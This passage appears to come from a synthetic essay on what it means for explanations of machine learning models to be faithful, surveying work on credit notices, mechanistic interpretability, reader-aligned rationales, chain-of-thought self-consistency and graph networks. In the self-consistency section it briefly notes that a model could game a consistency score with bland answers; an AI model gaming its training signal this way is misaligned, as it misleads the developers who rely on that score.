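The setting doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Dividing them avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but naming the factors whose correction would make the most difference would better serve the aim of helping applicants. The rules require the principal reasons but don't define "principal" precisely enough to settle which approach to use. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the assessment rule and the aggregation to future work, so even their worked example doesn't give a complete specification.

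Usefulness and faithfulness have different roles in a notice to an applicant. The purpose of the notice helps us decide which claim it should include, but whether that claim is true depends on the model. A notice that gave her income as the reason would be false if the model never used income, even if the notice helped her.

### What the framework leaves out

To fit the framework, an assessment rule may use the model only through its scores for the original and altered inputs. This excludes tests that examine the film program's code or a network's internal activity. Shanklin and colleagues find that all eight metrics judge explanations by the model's behavior, but this result follows partly from their own requirement.

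This matters for their case against rival concepts because the framework has no place for the tests of their own example of a rival, someone who thinks that the model's computation must run through the explanation. The omission isn't a mistake, since they define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behavior and say that their conclusion holds at least within that scope. But it leaves open whether rival concepts cause some of the wider disagreement.

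The common form is also weak evidence of a common concept, because some very odd metrics fit it. For example, a metric could reward a rationale when deleting it makes no difference to the model's score. That test would be sensible if the rationale claimed to list words the model ignored, but absurd if it claimed to list words that mattered.

We could extend the view to include claims about internal steps, such as "The program found 'great' and never looked for 'wonderful'." Faithfulness would then be a single relation, the accuracy of a claim about the model. That seems the most reasonable way to keep faithfulness as one property, but we would still need more than one method to measure it, since some claims can be checked by running the program and others only by reading its code.

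### One true explanation

Other researchers think the model itself determines which explanation is right. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behavior in terms of the structures it has learned. They distinguish behavioral faithfulness, which requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the explanation's steps to match the model's. They measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activity at each layer.

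The best argument for this position is the difference between the two sorting programs. Selection sort begins by finding the smallest number and insertion sort doesn't, regardless of what anyone wants the explanation for. Someone who asks how the list was sorted wants to know this, and a description of the outputs doesn't tell them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain such facts by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. According to that argument, a theory that keeps making correct new predictions is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. They reason that because networks make good predictions about new data, they probably contain structures that correspond to something real. Similarly, they argue that an explanation of a network probably comes close to the ur-explanation if it predicts the activity at every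 layer, including after interventions.

This is a good reason to take a successful explanation seriously, but it doesn't show that only one explanation could succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but in Méloux and colleagues' small networks, two different algorithms perfectly predicted the effect of every swap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest using statistical tests of circuits as evidence of explanatory faithfulness, though they concede that the significance levels used in practice may be much too weak.

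Even people who agree to look inside the network still have choices to make. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper that Ayonrinde co-wrote, require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component *f* that it covers:

*d*(*f*, reconstruction of *f*) ≤ ε

Someone has to choose the error measure *d*, the tolerance ε and the inputs to test. Suppose we explain one part of the film program as "adds 0.6 for 'great'" and leave out "wonderful". The error is zero on reviews that never use "wonderful", but 0.6 on "A wonderful film". Gauderis and colleagues accept that this makes faithfulness relative to these choices. They recommend ordinary data for checking whether an explanation matches the model's normal behavior, and data from interventions for checking whether it gets the causes right.

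If there is one true notion of this kind, a universal test would need white-box access and an agreed way of dividing a network into components. It also could not assess an attribution meant only to describe how outputs depend on inputs, unless we count every such attribution as unfaithful.

### The story people read into an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg also think the usual definition is incomplete, but they complete it by considering what people understand an explanation to mean. They studied two-part models like the one Ju and colleagues built, in which a selector highlights words for a predictor. Researchers generally call these highlights faithful because they are the predictor's only input.

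In one example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because it contains the word "Iran", then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor answers "negative", and the highlight correctly shows the only word it received. A reader would conclude that the reviewer's disappointment explains the answer, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed it.

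The example is invented, but an experiment suggests that real selectors can reveal the answer in unexpected ways. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict such models' decisions about film reviews from only the positions of the highlighted words. It was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions.

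They therefore separate two requirements. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the causes of the decision, and it is *aligned* if the model also behaves as people assume when they see the explanation. People might read a highlight as a summary the model made before deciding or as evidence it found afterward. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a way to guarantee that the second reading is correct. The model first answers from the full text, then a selector looks for words that lead the model to the same answer, and the system checks that they do. If the film program calls any score above 0.5 positive, "great" passes as evidence for our review because it scores 0.6 alone, but readers shouldn't take it as a complete account of the decision.

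This approach is useful because people act on what they understand, so a literally true explanation that is misunderstood can do as much harm as a false one. Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as a goal, and considering what readers understand does not make it one. We can ask readers what they take a highlight to mean without asking them whether it is true, and then test the model against their answer. Plausibility and faithfulness need to be kept separate because, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* warns, attributing humanlike intentions to a model can make an explanation more plausible without making it faithful.

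Readers may interpret the same explanation differently. If half the applicants read a credit notice as a list of the biggest factors and the other half read it as advice, the notice could be aligned for one group and misleading for the other. Shanklin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which reading the setting justifies, although applicants may not know which one that is. On Jacovi and Goldberg's view, a universal test would have to account for the readers as well as the model, and its result could change with the audience.

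### Self-consistency or usefulness

Because faithfulness is hard to define, perhaps researchers should aim for a property that is easier to check. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a faithful chain of thought as a special case of self-consistency. For example, if a model writes that it recommended a restaurant for its low prices, we can raise the prices in the question and check whether the recommendation changes as the explanation implies. A consistency function φ gives 0 if the model's behavior matches its description and −1 if it doesn't, and developers can train the model to raise the average score.

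A major advantage of this approach is that it requires no ground truth about the model's reasoning. Pres and colleagues consider the objection that the approach only moves the difficulty to the choice of φ. They reply that recognizing an inconsistency is usually easier than producing consistent behavior, and that language models can act as judges. That may make training easier, but someone still has to decide which changes to the question matter and what the explanation implies about them, much as with Shanklin and colleagues' specifications. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could satisfy φ by giving bland answers that avoid contradictions, so they would combine this training with rewards for helpfulness.

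A universal test of self-consistency would need a list of every relation that ought to hold, and even then the test wouldn't establish how the model reached its answer. Versions A and B of the film program would get the same result on such a test, for the reason given earlier about black-box tests.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Advice to "pay your bills on time" could help many people whom the lender refused for other reasons, but a notice that gave late payment as the reason would still be false. We can often observe usefulness directly, for example by sending two kinds of credit notice to similar applicants and seeing which group is more likely to qualify for a loan a year later. That result may matter most to a charity that advises borrowers. But a test of usefulness would need a different standard for each purpose, so it couldn't be universal in the intended sense.

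Usefulness is a legitimate consideration in deciding how much error to accept. In their earlier paper on defining faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a way to tell when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. An engineer who wants a rough idea of what went wrong can tolerate more error than an applicant who has to decide which debts to repay. Their purposes affect how faithful an explanation must be, but faithfulness is still the property to measure.

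### Perfectly faithful and uninformative

Azzolin and colleagues raise the most basic doubt, which is whether faithfulness is always worth pursuing. For networks that process graphs, they call an explanation strictly faithful if changes outside it never affect the output and changes inside it always do. They then consider *injective* networks, which, roughly, never treat two different inputs as the same. Researchers value injectivity because it lets a network distinguish more graphs.

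In such a network, every part of the input that can reach the output affects it, if only slightly. Azzolin and colleagues prove that when the network classifies a whole graph, such as a molecule, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. When it classifies a single node using *L* layers, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything within *L* steps of that node. They prove this for tasks with two possible answers and for changes that add nothing new to the graph.

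We could write these explanations before training the network, because they don't depend on what it learns. For these networks, checking whether the explanation includes the whole graph or neighborhood and nothing else is a necessary and sufficient test of strict faithfulness. But the test doesn't help a chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule made the network classify it as toxic.

The trouble comes from a very strict specification, under which a change of one millionth in the output counts as much as a complete reversal. Azzolin and colleagues note that accepting explanations that are faithful enough allows smaller and more informative ones, though we then have to choose how large a change to ignore. The result also doesn't apply to modular networks, in which one part selects a piece of the graph and another answers from that piece alone. In those networks, a strictly faithful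 explanation can be informative.

Azzolin and colleagues don't recommend giving up on faithfulness either. They prove that it matters when a modular network has to work in new conditions. For example, a network might select exactly the part of a molecule that determines toxicity, while the rest of the molecule still affects its answer. The answer could then change when the irrelevant parts change, as they might in data from another laboratory. Azzolin and other co-authors later developed the test mentioned earlier for detecting graph explanations that have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer.
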